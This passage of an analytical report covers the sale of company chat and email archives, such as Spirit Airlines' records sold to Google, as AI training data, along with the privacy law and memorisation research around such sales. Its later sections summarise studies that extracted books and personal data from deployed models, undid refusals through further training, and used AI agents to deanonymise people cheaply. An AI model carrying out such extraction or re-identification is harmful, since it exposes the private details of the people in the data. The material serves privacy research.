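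Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji also warned that such sales would encourage employers to collect as much data as possible about their staff, in case they could sell it in a bankruptcy. Bankruptcy sales alone seem unlikely to have this effect, since few managers plan for their company's failure and $10 million is a small sum for an airline. The effect is more plausible at healthy companies, where a yearly licence fee would give managers a much better reason to keep everything. Mercor told Business Insider that it already helps companies license their operating records to AI laboratories.

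### The union's objection and the settlement

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA didn't try to stop the sale. It told the court that it accepted Spirit's right to make money from its data, and that its members' concern was confidentiality. The union argued that the contract's safeguards were designed for consumers, even though the data was "disproportionately employee-facing".

The union also objected that removing names doesn't make a record harmless. A letter disciplining a crew member is confidential even without the name, and colleagues may recognise the incident. Its other worry was a clause that required the cleaning to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person or event must stay connected. In practice, a contractor would replace an employee's name with the same code throughout that person's emails, time cards and pay records.

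Google also had much control over the cleaning. Under the August agreement, Spirit would hand the records to a contractor that Google chose or accepted. Google could review and comment on the work, and the contractor had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction. Google, which wanted the most detailed records, would have supervised the removal of detail, although The Next Web fairly called these terms standard commercial drafting.

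On October 8, 121 members of Congress, led by Representative Steven Horsford and Senator Elizabeth Warren, pointed out in a letter that Spirit had collected far more private information about its employees than about its customers, who had stronger protection (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked Google and Spirit to agree with the workers on a method for cleaning the data, arrange an independent review, and promise not to draw conclusions about identifiable groups of staff. They also asked for the removal of training, payroll and time records, and of any emails and chats containing information about flight attendants.

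Their most distinctive argument was about safety. Airlines run voluntary programmes in which pilots and other staff report fatigue, mistakes and near misses, and people report their own errors because they trust the reports will stay confidential. If those reports ended up in an AI company's training data, even by accident, crews at every airline would have a reason to report less. This would harm even passengers who had never flown with Spirit, and no payment from Google to Spirit's creditors would make up for it.

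The parties reached a settlement on November 9. Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, will check the data cleaning. According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the contractor must estimate the risk that somebody could identify passengers or employees from the cleaned records, and can't certify the records until the assessor has examined that estimate. Google must keep the data confidential and may not try to identify anyone in it. It must also process the data in a secure environment (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*).

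*AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026), from the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, calls this a historic win for worker privacy. The union got most of what it had asked for, and other unions also dropped their objections. The members of Congress got less of what they had asked for. The emails and chats stayed in the sale, the reported exclusions don't mention payroll or time records, and the reported ban covers identifying people but not drawing conclusions about a group, such as the crew at one airport.

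Judge Lane found that the cleaning procedures complied with the applicable data protection laws. Those laws contain few provisions about employees, so the test was fairly easy to pass. Because the unions had withdrawn, he never had to decide whether employees' confidentiality could block a sale. Experts told Law360 (*Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*) that the union's objection raised novel legal questions, which the settlement leaves open. Workers at the next failed company can cite the Spirit terms as a model, but they will have to negotiate for them, and most American workers have no union to do it.

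### Whether the cleaned records are still useful

Cleaning the records might remove what made them worth buying, a concern experts raised with Law360 in *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*. Google has faced a similar problem with its search data. European regulators told it to share the data with rivals, and found that its first anonymisation proposal would have removed 90 to 100 percent of unique search queries. Google had an obvious reason to give its rivals as little as possible, but rare wording also often identifies a person.

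Office records should keep more of their value when names are replaced, because much of their value for training AI agents lies in the order of events. Suppose a crew scheduler reports a broken screen to the IT department, and the ticket leads to a dozen emails, a software change, and a second ticket confirming the fix. Replacing each name with a consistent code preserves that sequence, which is why the contract required records to stay connected.

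The messages are harder to anonymise. TechSpot notes that conversations can reveal who somebody is even after their name and address are removed. A chat about "the captain who turned back over Haiti" contains no name, but hundreds of colleagues would know who was meant. Software would have to delete every phrase like this to keep people from being recognised, which would make many chats unreadable.

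The bidding offers some evidence about how much Google thinks it lost. The price stayed at $10 million after Google gave up the medical, disciplinary and safety records, so it probably didn't need them much. Mercor's higher offer for the raw records is only weak evidence that cleaning destroys value, because Mercor later bid even more, $7.5 million, for the cleaned ones. It may have wanted to control the cleaning itself.

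### Copies, leaks and promises

Keeping the records connected also makes it easier to identify the people in them. Someone who knows that a flight attendant missed a particular flight because of a family emergency could learn the attendant's code if the crew schedule shows which one was missing from that flight. They could then link everything else filed under that code to the attendant, including years of messages. The assessor has to find such risks before Google receives the data, but must judge 600 million messages without knowing what outsiders already know about the people who wrote them.

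Regulators disagree about how strict to be. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, adopted a test that data fails if someone could draw a specific conclusion about a person from it, even without finding that person's record. Spirit's contractor has to meet only the California standard and, for health information, a federal rule. Connected records would be less likely to pass the European test.

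The ban on re-identification binds Google, which has a reputation to protect and would face a lawsuit if caught breaking it. The August agreement also let Google pass the records on to other companies that accepted the same restrictions. The records could change hands any number of times, and nobody had to disclose who held them. It is unclear how much of that right survived the confidentiality terms agreed in November. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, "someone always finds an opening". Bhatnagar sells privacy services, and "always" is an exaggeration, but Google's promise would not bind a thief who stole the records.

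The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell noticed that Google has argued the opposite in two competition disputes, where it resisted giving search data to rivals on the grounds that truly anonymising it is close to impossible. The two positions are compatible for maintenance tickets, which are unlike search queries, but Spirit's emails are probably closer to the queries.

The November terms make misuse by Google less likely, and a union that negotiated them can complain more easily than employees who had only Google's word. But nobody can enforce the terms until someone discovers a breach. A former flight attendant whose messages appeared in a leak in 2031, under a code number instead of a name, would have to recognise them and then show that they came from Google's copy and not from an earlier theft at Spirit or one of its contractors.

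## Work messages and files sold by small companies and individuals

Most companies that sell their office records are far smaller than Spirit, and they usually sell them without a judge or union involved. When the transcription company cielo24 closed, its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, sold thirteen years of chat messages, emails, work tickets and stored files as AI training data. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026) reports that cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which helped it settle its bills.

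Few sellers earn that much. The broker that handled the sale says a typical payment is $10,000 to $100,000, and its own totals suggest that many sellers got less. Other brokers have mentioned sums of up to $2 million, but only in pitches to companies that might sell. Buyers want the records mainly to build practice environments, which they can also build from tasks that hired experts write. AI companies can also learn a good deal about work from their own customers' conversations.

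### Why developers want office records

AI companies hope to sell agents, which are models that use software to do jobs with many steps, such as repairing a website or chasing an unpaid invoice. The web has plenty of finished reports and working code, but much less of the requests, wrong guesses and help from colleagues that came before them, because people write those things in private office software.

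Sellers often give a different reason. Bobby Samuels runs Protege, a data broker that finds, cleans and resells other people's data. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports him saying that AI laboratories have scraped essentially the whole internet and now need real exchanges between people. The first claim is an exaggeration, since the largest disclosed training sets are about a tenth the size of Epoch's estimate of usable public text. The second is a better explanation, because even the whole web contains few examples of people working together in an office.

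Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives planning a coworker's birthday celebration as an example of a task for a practice environment. According to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which reproduces much of the Forbes article, the startup micro1 sells AI laboratories a mock holding company called Roots, where agents practise financial work and manage complicated calendars.

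The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on practice environments. That figure covered environments of every kind, so only a fraction of the money could have gone to archives. Investors have valued Prime Intellect and Fleet, two startups in this business, at around $1 billion each, according to Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*.

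### From a help-desk ticket to a scored task

科创板日报 describes the kind of record buyers want. An employee reports in an IT ticket that they can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat program, and an email gives the solution. The change they made is stored on GitHub, a service where programmers keep code and its history.

Suppose the ticket arrived at 9:02 one Tuesday, and by 11:30 the engineers had worked out that a recent update was cutting long passwords short. A company building a practice environment could use the episode like this:

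1. Software links the four records by ticket number, time and people, and replaces each person's name with the same invented name throughout.
2. The builder recreates the office as it stood at 9:01. It sets up copies of the chat, email and ticket programs, loads everything staff had written by then, and restores the faulty code. It leaves out everything after 9:02 because those messages give away the answer.
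3. The agent receives the ticket and starts work. It can search old messages, change the code and question its colleagues. A second model plays the colleagues, using facts from the real Slack discussion.
4. A program scores the result. It tries to log in with a 40-character password, checks that short passwords still work and wrong ones still fail, and looks for a reply to the employee who complained.
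5. The builder tests the scoring program on the real events. It should fail the code from 9:01 and pass the engineers' own repair.
6. The agent attempts the task many times. If 10 attempts in 100 succeed, training makes the behaviour in those ten more likely.

The engineers' repair is especially useful in the fifth step because it proves that the task can be solved with the information in the office. The irrelevant messages also help, because finding one remark about the update among thousands about lunch and holidays is closer to real work than reading a tidy description of the fault. Ali Ansari, who runs micro1, told Forbes that models can't be tested accurately without this noise. He sells such environments, but the claim is plausible.

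Many records would be dropped because their outcomes are hard to check or missing. A program can check a password much more easily than it can judge whether someone handled an angry customer well, and a thread that ends with "let's talk at lunch" doesn't show how the matter was resolved.

### Payments and offers in 2026

The best-documented broker is SimpleClosure, which handles the payroll, tax and legal work of shutting down a startup. By April 2026 it had arranged nearly 100 data sales in about a year. heise's *Lucrative internal data* puts the total paid at more than $1 million. If the total was close to $1 million, the average sale brought about $10,000, the bottom of the range that SimpleClosure quotes. cielo24 alone would account for a fifth of the money or more, so many of the other sellers must have received less than $10,000. The total could have been as high as $3 million, but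 a broker promoting a new service would probably have said so.

That month SimpleClosure opened Asset Hub, a platform where closing companies can sell code, messages and documents. In June Google invited developers of popular Android apps to sell it the code behind their current and archived projects, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Google promised them, "This is non-exclusive. You keep 100% of your IP." Those are good terms for a small owner, who could sell the same code to someone else. Nobody outside the pilot knows what Google offered to pay.

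Companies that aren't failing get offers as well. In late June Warmly, a startup that makes AI agents, announced that the software company HubSpot was buying it. Eight days later Mercor, which would go on to be the runner-up for Spirit's records, emailed Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald. It offered up to $300,000 to buy or license Warmly's chats, code records, project files and meeting transcripts. Greenwald turned down this offer and several similar approaches. Warmly already had a buyer, so it presumably needed the money less than a failing company would.

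By August 2026, Protege had handled at least $100 million of data deals that year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. This seems to be the full value of the deals, so Protege's own income would be smaller. The figure also doesn't show how much of the data came from offices. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX had discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train its Grok models.

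Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup this year, netted roughly $25,000 for the company's code through SimpleClosure and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). By October, Asset Hub had handled over 150 deals, although it isn't clear whether these include the earlier hundred deals. SimpleClosure said 47 percent of its deals now included code or data, and a competitor, Sunset, also had a fast-growing resale business.

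SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. Over 150 deals, $10 million would be about $67,000 each, more than six times the April average, though the true average is probably lower because more sales should close by December. The increase may reflect higher prices or sales by bigger companies, but the total is a forecast by a company that wants more founders to use its service.

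The largest sums come from brokers' emails. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one that mentioned a possible $2 million. The pitches also cited more than $45 billion in spending on private data by AI laboratories. That figure is 450 times the value of Protege's deals, and the summary gives no source for it, so it is best treated as sales talk.

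| When (2026) | Seller | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April | Nearly 100 startups, through SimpleClosure | Quoted as $10,000 to $100,000 each | Sold |
| By April | cielo24 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Sold |
| Early July | Warmly | Up to $300,000 | Warmly refused |
| By October | Miskell's startup | About $25,000 for code and $15,000 for workspace data | Code sold, second payment pending |
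| By November | Unnamed companies | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Offers only |

The five years of chat at a firm of twenty, about 15.6 million tokens, would cost $640 per million tokens if sold for $10,000 and $6,400 if sold for $100,000. These figures overstate the price per token if the sale also includes emails, files and code, as it usually does. Still, small companies seem to get more per token than large ones. Based on the August count, Google paid about $500 per million tokens for Spirit's messages. SmarterArticles reports that a court filing released in November listed 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, which lowers the price to about $40 under the same assumptions about message length. A buyer probably learns much less from each additional message between crew schedulers as the number of messages grows.

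### Offers to individuals

In October the reporter Jules Roscoe described an even smaller deal in *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. Handshake, a job-search platform that also recruits people to train AI models, offered $1,000 per "case", meaning all the documents behind one news story. A case needed at least 50 documents in three file types. Handshake wanted the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, drafts, editor's markup and any later correction, and said the progression from draft to published piece to correction was the most useful thing a newsroom has.

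The reason is probably the same as for the password fault. A correction shows that both the reporter and the editor missed a mistake, and the notes may contain the fact that would have revealed it. A developer could give a model the notes and the draft and score whether it finds the mistake.

If the 50 documents average 1,000 words, a case has 62,500 tokens and costs $16,000 per million tokens. That is 200 times the price of the text in a used novel, and about nine times the cost Kandpal and Raffel calculated for paying people to write ordinary text from scratch. But a recent advertisement for a journalist to check AI-written news offered up to $110 an hour. At that rate, the $1,000 price of a case buys only nine hours, which is too little time to invent a convincing set of notes, interviews and drafts for a news story.

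Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept, but took a meeting to find out more. Selling the notes would have raised problems beyond Roscoe's feelings about AI. The people interviewed had agreed to talk to a reporter, and some may have been promised that nobody else would learn their names. A staff reporter's employer may own the notes.

Verb, a marketplace for consumers' personal data, aims at a much larger group of sellers. Users install a tracker that records shopping, social media and other activity, and switch off any categories they want to keep private. They set their own price, with a suggestion from Verb based on how much they share, and can refuse to sell to particular companies. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly have struggled to catch on.

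Verb excludes text messages, passwords and health data. This is sensible, but text messages are the data on a phone that most resemble a corpus. An agent might learn from a record of how people shop online, though the record would contain little writing.

Meta released a coding agent that costs significantly less for customers who let the company train on their work. This is a simpler way to pay individuals because they don't have to find a buyer, and it gives Meta records of current work as people do it. For a programmer with one small project, the discount could easily be worth more than a broker would pay.

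### What makes one archive worth more than another

Surge AI buys office data to build practice environments. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, told MIT Technology Review that varied, detailed Slack conversations from one firm may be more valuable than all of another firm's chat, email and calendar records. A firm's 200,000 messages about software faults, refunds and contract disputes would cover many more kinds of task than two million messages about shift swaps.

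Records from healthcare and finance sell for more, according to heise. There is probably less public material about how those offices work, and their tasks matter to customers who can pay a lot for an agent. These records also contain the most information that has to be removed, such as patients' details in a clinic's chat.

Links between records matter because a ticket without the later code change has no answer to check against. The number of usable tasks is therefore a better guide to an archive's value than the number of tokens. Suppose the firm of twenty received five tickets a week for 50 weeks a year, or 1,250 over five years, and sold the archive for $40,000. If one ticket in ten has a complete trail and an outcome that software can score, the buyer gets 125 tasks at $320 each. If only one in fifty does, the buyer gets 25 tasks at $1,600 each. The buyer must also pay to clean the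 records and build the environment.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the results justify the price. MIT Technology Review found that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. In a simple test, a developer could train one copy of a model on 1,000 tasks from archives and another on 1,000 tasks written by experts, then compare them on office work that neither had seen. Developers may have done this privately. Their repeated purchases suggest they see some benefit, but fear of missing out could also explain the purchases.

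Landymore objects that a company that went out of business may be a poor example for a model to learn from. This matters less for routine tasks, because a startup can repair its login page correctly and still run out of customers, and the scoring program checks the repair. It matters more for judgements such as which customers to pursue or when to cut prices, where a buyer would be wise not to treat what the staff did as the right answer.

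Supply also affects prices. Huxiu's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) says the failure rate of American startups rose 58 percent in 2024, which gives buyers more archives to choose from. Buyers and sellers still negotiate each price separately.

### Hired experts and customers' conversations

An AI developer can also hire people to write the tasks. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes startups that employ experts in medicine, law and software and build imitations of programs such as Excel and the customer database Salesforce. *Feeding the machine* reports that Mercor, which began by supplying experts, reached annualised revenue of $500 million. Handshake's AI division took in $1 billion of gross revenue within fifteen months, a hundred times what SimpleClosure expected to return to startups by the end of 2026.

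Experts have clear advantages over archives because they can write a task on any subject the developer chooses, supply a known answer, and leave out real people. But the offices they invent tend to be tidy, and inventing five years of half-finished conversations takes a lot of work. A developer could use both, with archives showing what a real office looks like and experts filling the gaps. Demand for archives would then stay modest, because the developer would need a varied set of examples rather than every archive on offer.

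AI companies also have a huge supply of text from their own users. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations from ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). They don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to remove personal details first, though it misses some. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

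Many of these conversations are about work. In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, the investor Chavez (2026) warns businesses that AI companies are learning how businesses do their work from the prompts they send. This is an opinion, and what an AI company may do with a business customer's prompts depends on the contract. But the concern is reasonable, especially for programming. Cursor, an AI coding tool, has pointed out that its users produce the kind of training data that laboratories pay for.

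A chatbot conversation contains the question and the reply, but often not whether the advice worked or what colleagues thought of it. Work archives have the greatest advantage over these conversations for jobs that several people share over days or weeks. This advantage will shrink as agents do more of that work themselves, because the companies that run the agents could then collect the whole sequence, including the outcome.

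Chatbot users have less control over how their messages are used than a founder selling an archive does. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern how a chatbot might use people's confidences to influence them, so a lot depends on the companies' promises.

### Who owns an office message

Sellers' main defence is that the records belong to the company. American copyright law mostly supports this claim, and a company can license what its staff wrote as part of the job without their permission.

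But the company doesn't own everything in its archive. Customers and suppliers normally keep the copyright in their own emails, and freelancers often keep theirs unless they signed it away in writing. Startups rely heavily on contractors, so contractors' rights could cover much of a small archive. The company may not own employees' personal messages either, since writing them may not be part of their jobs. An old code history is a good place to check who wrote what, since it usually names the author of each change. SmarterArticles raises the question of how a buyer can prove that a seller had the right to sell such a history.

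Even if a company owns the copyright in its messages, it may not be allowed to disclose what they contain. A contract with a customer may require confidentiality, and a medical or financial firm has legal duties to its patients or clients. The lawyer Greg Ewing called this kind of data "legally radioactive" in MIT Technology Review. A company that has closed can't pay damages, so anyone with a claim may seek them from the buyer.

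European rules are stricter. A company there needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and bankruptcy doesn't create one. Constantin therefore argues that a defunct company can't sell data it never had a right to. A Berlin startup may own its employees' messages but have no lawful way to sell them with the personal details included.

The workers' objection is more about what they expected when they wrote the messages than about who owns them. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that staff have come to depend on tools like Slack. "It's not generic data," he said. "It's identifiable people." Someone who tells a colleague about a divorce or complains about a manager would reasonably expect that the employer might read the message, but few would have expected an AI company to buy it.

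Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, thinks employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, and notes that no federal law bans such sales. Asking staff for consent would often be affordable. If a closing firm had 100 current and former employees, and finding and asking each took half an hour at $30 an hour, the cost would be $1,500, less than 4 percent of a $40,000 sale. Refusals are a bigger problem, because removing one engineer's messages would break the threads that the buyer is paying for. Customers would also be much harder to ask.

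Money could persuade some people, but proceeds from these sales typically go to senior creditors and investors, according to MIT Technology Review. If the firm of twenty split the whole $40,000 among its staff, each would get $2,000. That is more than Handshake offered for one of Roscoe's cases, but it would pay for five years of messages, and investors who had lost money on the firm would probably object.

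### Washington state's Worker Data Privacy Act

A bill in Washington state, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would stop employers from selling or transferring workers' data to train AI, even with personal details removed, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins says it would also effectively bar employers from training their own models on workers' messages. Representative Mary Fosse, the sponsor, said current law lets an employer treat messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

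The bill's most important feature is that it covers de-identified records. The Spirit settlement relies on a contractor to clean the messages and an assessor to check the work. A startup selling its archive for $40,000 can't afford much of either. With a ban, no one has to judge how well each archive was cleaned, and workers who object to the sale itself have their objection met. But a ban would also block sales of harmless records, and founders like Johnson would lose money they could use to pay their companies' debts, sometimes including wages.

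Supporters also worry about companies still in business. EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* (2026) repeats the group's warning from the Spirit case that employers will hoard worker data if they can sell it. Brokers' pitches to operating companies strengthen that warning, because a firm that could earn $350,000 from its files has a reason to stop deleting them, and perhaps to record more meetings.

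The bill may not pass. An earlier Washington bill on employers' use of worker data, HB 1672, failed to get out of the state House in 2025, and lawmakers reintroduced it in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington advances bills regulating employer use of AI and electronic monitoring*. *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have adopted general privacy laws based on a bill Washington lawmakers introduced in 2019, but Washington still hasn't passed one. The state's attorney general, Nick Brown, is pushing lawmakers to try again.

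Any ban on transferring worker data would also need an exception for ordinary mergers, because a company that buys another normally gets its email and chat along with everything else. An AI developer could then try to use the exception by buying a failing startup for its archive. With typical payments of $10,000 to $100,000, most archives aren't worth the trouble of taking on a company's debts, but a large one might be.

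## What a model can reveal about the people in a private archive

A buyer who keeps a company's archive private can still expose the people in it, because a model trained on their messages may repeat them. Researchers have studied this for years using the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A stranger would probably struggle to extract a particular person's details from a model if they appeared only once among trillions of training tokens. The risk is much higher when a developer trains repeatedly on a small archive. It is higher still if someone gets the records themselves, because software can now put names to anonymous text for a few dollars a person.

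### Addresses in the Enron emails

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published Enron's internal emails in 2003 after investigating the company. The version researchers share has more than 500,000 emails from 150 people, according to *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026). It leaves out attachments and some messages that former employees asked to have removed. Nobody replaced the names with codes, a step Spirit's contractor has to take.

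The Enron emails later became part of the Pile, a free collection of training text. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested three models trained on it, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. They took 3,238 people's names and email addresses from the corpus, leaving out Enron's own addresses because those are easy to guess from a person's name.

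When the researchers supplied the 200 tokens that came before an address in the original email, the largest model completed 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8 percent. The smallest completed 1.1 percent. When they supplied only the person's name, most prompts recovered one address or none. The best prompt recovered 40, or 1.24 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for addresses that weren't in the training text.

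In tests by Huang and colleagues, the model had often memorized how a passage continued without linking the email address in it to its owner. They considered the risk to any particular person low, because anyone who already has the 200 tokens before an address can usually read the address in the same email.

That is less reassuring if the attacker doesn't care whose details come out. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also trained on the emails. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email header, and its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron corpus. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that earlier studies recovered phone numbers, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers from models trained on the same emails.

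### Why models retain some passages

Memorisation means that a model retains a training passage closely enough to reproduce it. Suppose an email says, "Please call Dora on 555-0142." A model can learn from thousands of other emails that a name often follows "please call", but nothing else in the training text predicts those digits, so the model can predict them only by retaining them. Each time the model trains on the email, it becomes a little more likely to predict the digits, and training on later text tends to gradually undo the change.

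Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) measured what models can reveal of their training text by planting passages in it. They inserted biographies, chats and book extracts, some once and others up to 256 times, into sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

For the same number of copies, the models memorised less from the larger set. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. A model given the passages only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter retained more than one given them throughout.

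When an attacker had most of a biography that appeared 16 times in the smaller set, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the missing details almost every time. The model did much worse when given only the person's name. In a test with chats, it had to choose which of ten usernames belonged to a person with certain interests. It was right 34 percent of the time for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

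Models trained on many paraphrases of a biography still revealed personal details. At high repetition, the larger model did better on questions containing only a name when it had trained on paraphrases than when it had trained on exact copies.

If a developer puts the five years of chat from a firm of twenty into a 33-trillion-token pretraining set, each message is a tiny part of the whole and may appear only once. But a developer who wants the model to learn what is in the archive will probably train on it late, and may first expand it into hundreds of reworded passages, as Yang and colleagues did with their articles. Late training, repetition and varied wording all make details about the people in the archive easier to recover.

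Small languages may add to the risk. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text. It also cites an argument that some estimates of memorisation are too high because the prompts contained clues to the answer.

### Books recovered from deployed models

The strongest recent evidence from commercial models concerns books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words, which are very unlikely to occur by chance.

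Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Most experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and even those results don't represent ordinary books, because the researchers had mainly chosen ones that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. They reported their findings to the companies and waited 90 days, after which the method still worked on some of the systems.

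Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can make a chatbot reproduce text that it normally won't. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on books left out of that training. Before the training, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest reproduced passages exceeded 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, while training on stories written by a model had little effect.

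Their headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is much weaker. It counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five-word matches often happen by chance, that the plot summaries may give away the wording, and that researchers normally require matches of about 37 words. Cooper also worked on the Ahmed study and accepts the longest passages as genuine, so the objection isn't a general denial that models memorise books.

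The paper's own breakdown mostly supports Cooper. In the tests on unrelated authors, matches covered 48.5 percent of the text on average, but only 5.6 percent of the matched words, or about 3 percent of a typical book, were in passages of more than 50 words. There were exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* in long passages, for example.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to a private archive, because a famous novel appears online many times, in pirated copies and quotations, while an office email may exist in only one mailbox. The finding about further training still applies to archives. A model may still contain somebody's message even if the chatbot refuses to repeat it, and a customer who can train the model further may be able to undo the refusal.

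### Taking the names out

De-identification is meant to protect people whatever happens to the model. It starts with direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and staff numbers, each of which identifies one person on its own. Software can find most of them because they have a recognisable form.

Quasi-identifiers, details that are common on their own but rare in combination, are harder to handle. An early study by Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. This is plausible because about 33,000 zip code areas, 29,000 possible birth dates over 80 years and two genders make about 1.9 billion combinations, more than five for every resident.

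Identifying details are harder to obscure in free text than in a table, where someone can replace a column of birth dates with birth years. In free text, people mention such details in passing and in any form.

Suppose a firm of twenty people sells its chat logs after replacing every name with a number. Person 7 writes one Monday, "Back from Lyon, the talk went fine, nobody asked about the freezer sensors." Person 12 asks about the race. Person 7 replies, "1:52, not bad with this knee." The thread contains no names, addresses or phone numbers. But the conference programme lists one talk about freezer sensors, and the results of the Lyon half marathon would confirm the speaker's identity. Anyone who makes the connection then knows who wrote all of Person 7's other messages, including one from March about a hospital appointment.

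Removing every mention of Lyon, the talk, the sensors and the race would leave almost nothing of the conversation. Giving Person 7 a new number in each thread would protect the March message, but it would break the links between threads that buyers want.

### Putting the names back

Until recently, re-identifying people from their writing took a skilled investigator hours, which protected anyone not worth the trouble. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could do it. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify each user. It correctly named 226, or 67 percent. About nine in ten of the names it offered were right, and it often declined to guess when unsure. Each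 attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. By the researchers' own judgement, it identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and got two wrong.

People who write more are easier to identify. In a test where software tried to match two halves of each Reddit user's posts about films, it identified 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at the same level of accuracy. An employee's five years of messages would contain far more than ten such details.

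The Hacker News users in the study were easy to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. Many flight attendants have written much less online for an agent to match. But the cost would hardly deter anyone. One attempt for each of Spirit's 80,000 email accounts would cost $80,000 to $320,000, and one for each person in the firm of twenty would cost at most $80 in total.

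### A mathematical limit on what one passage can do

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one piece of its training text. At each training step, the software caps how far one passage can change the parameters, then adds random noise large enough to hide what remains. For any outcome, such as the model reciting a certain phone number, the guarantee is:

chance with the passage ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

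The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, on 13 trillion tokens. Its ε is at most 2, so e^ε is at most about 7.4, and its δ is about one in ten billion. A model that has never seen a stranger's ten-digit phone number has about one chance in ten billion of guessing it. If the number was in only one of VaultGemma's training passages, the guarantee keeps the chance below one in a billion.

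The guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, though, not everything a person wrote. With two passages the multiplier is 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55, and each further passage multiplies it by 7.4 again. If the phone number is in an email signature that appears in a dozen passages, the formula no longer gives a useful limit. Someone who types 500 words a day for five years fills about 760 passages. Expanding an archive into reworded copies would weaken the protection in the same way, unless the developer made the guarantee cover each original document together with all its copies.

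The protection may be stronger in practice than the mathematical guarantee. The VaultGemma team sampled about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

This privacy protection lowers the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma's scores out of 100 with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a somewhat larger OpenAI model from 2019.

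| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
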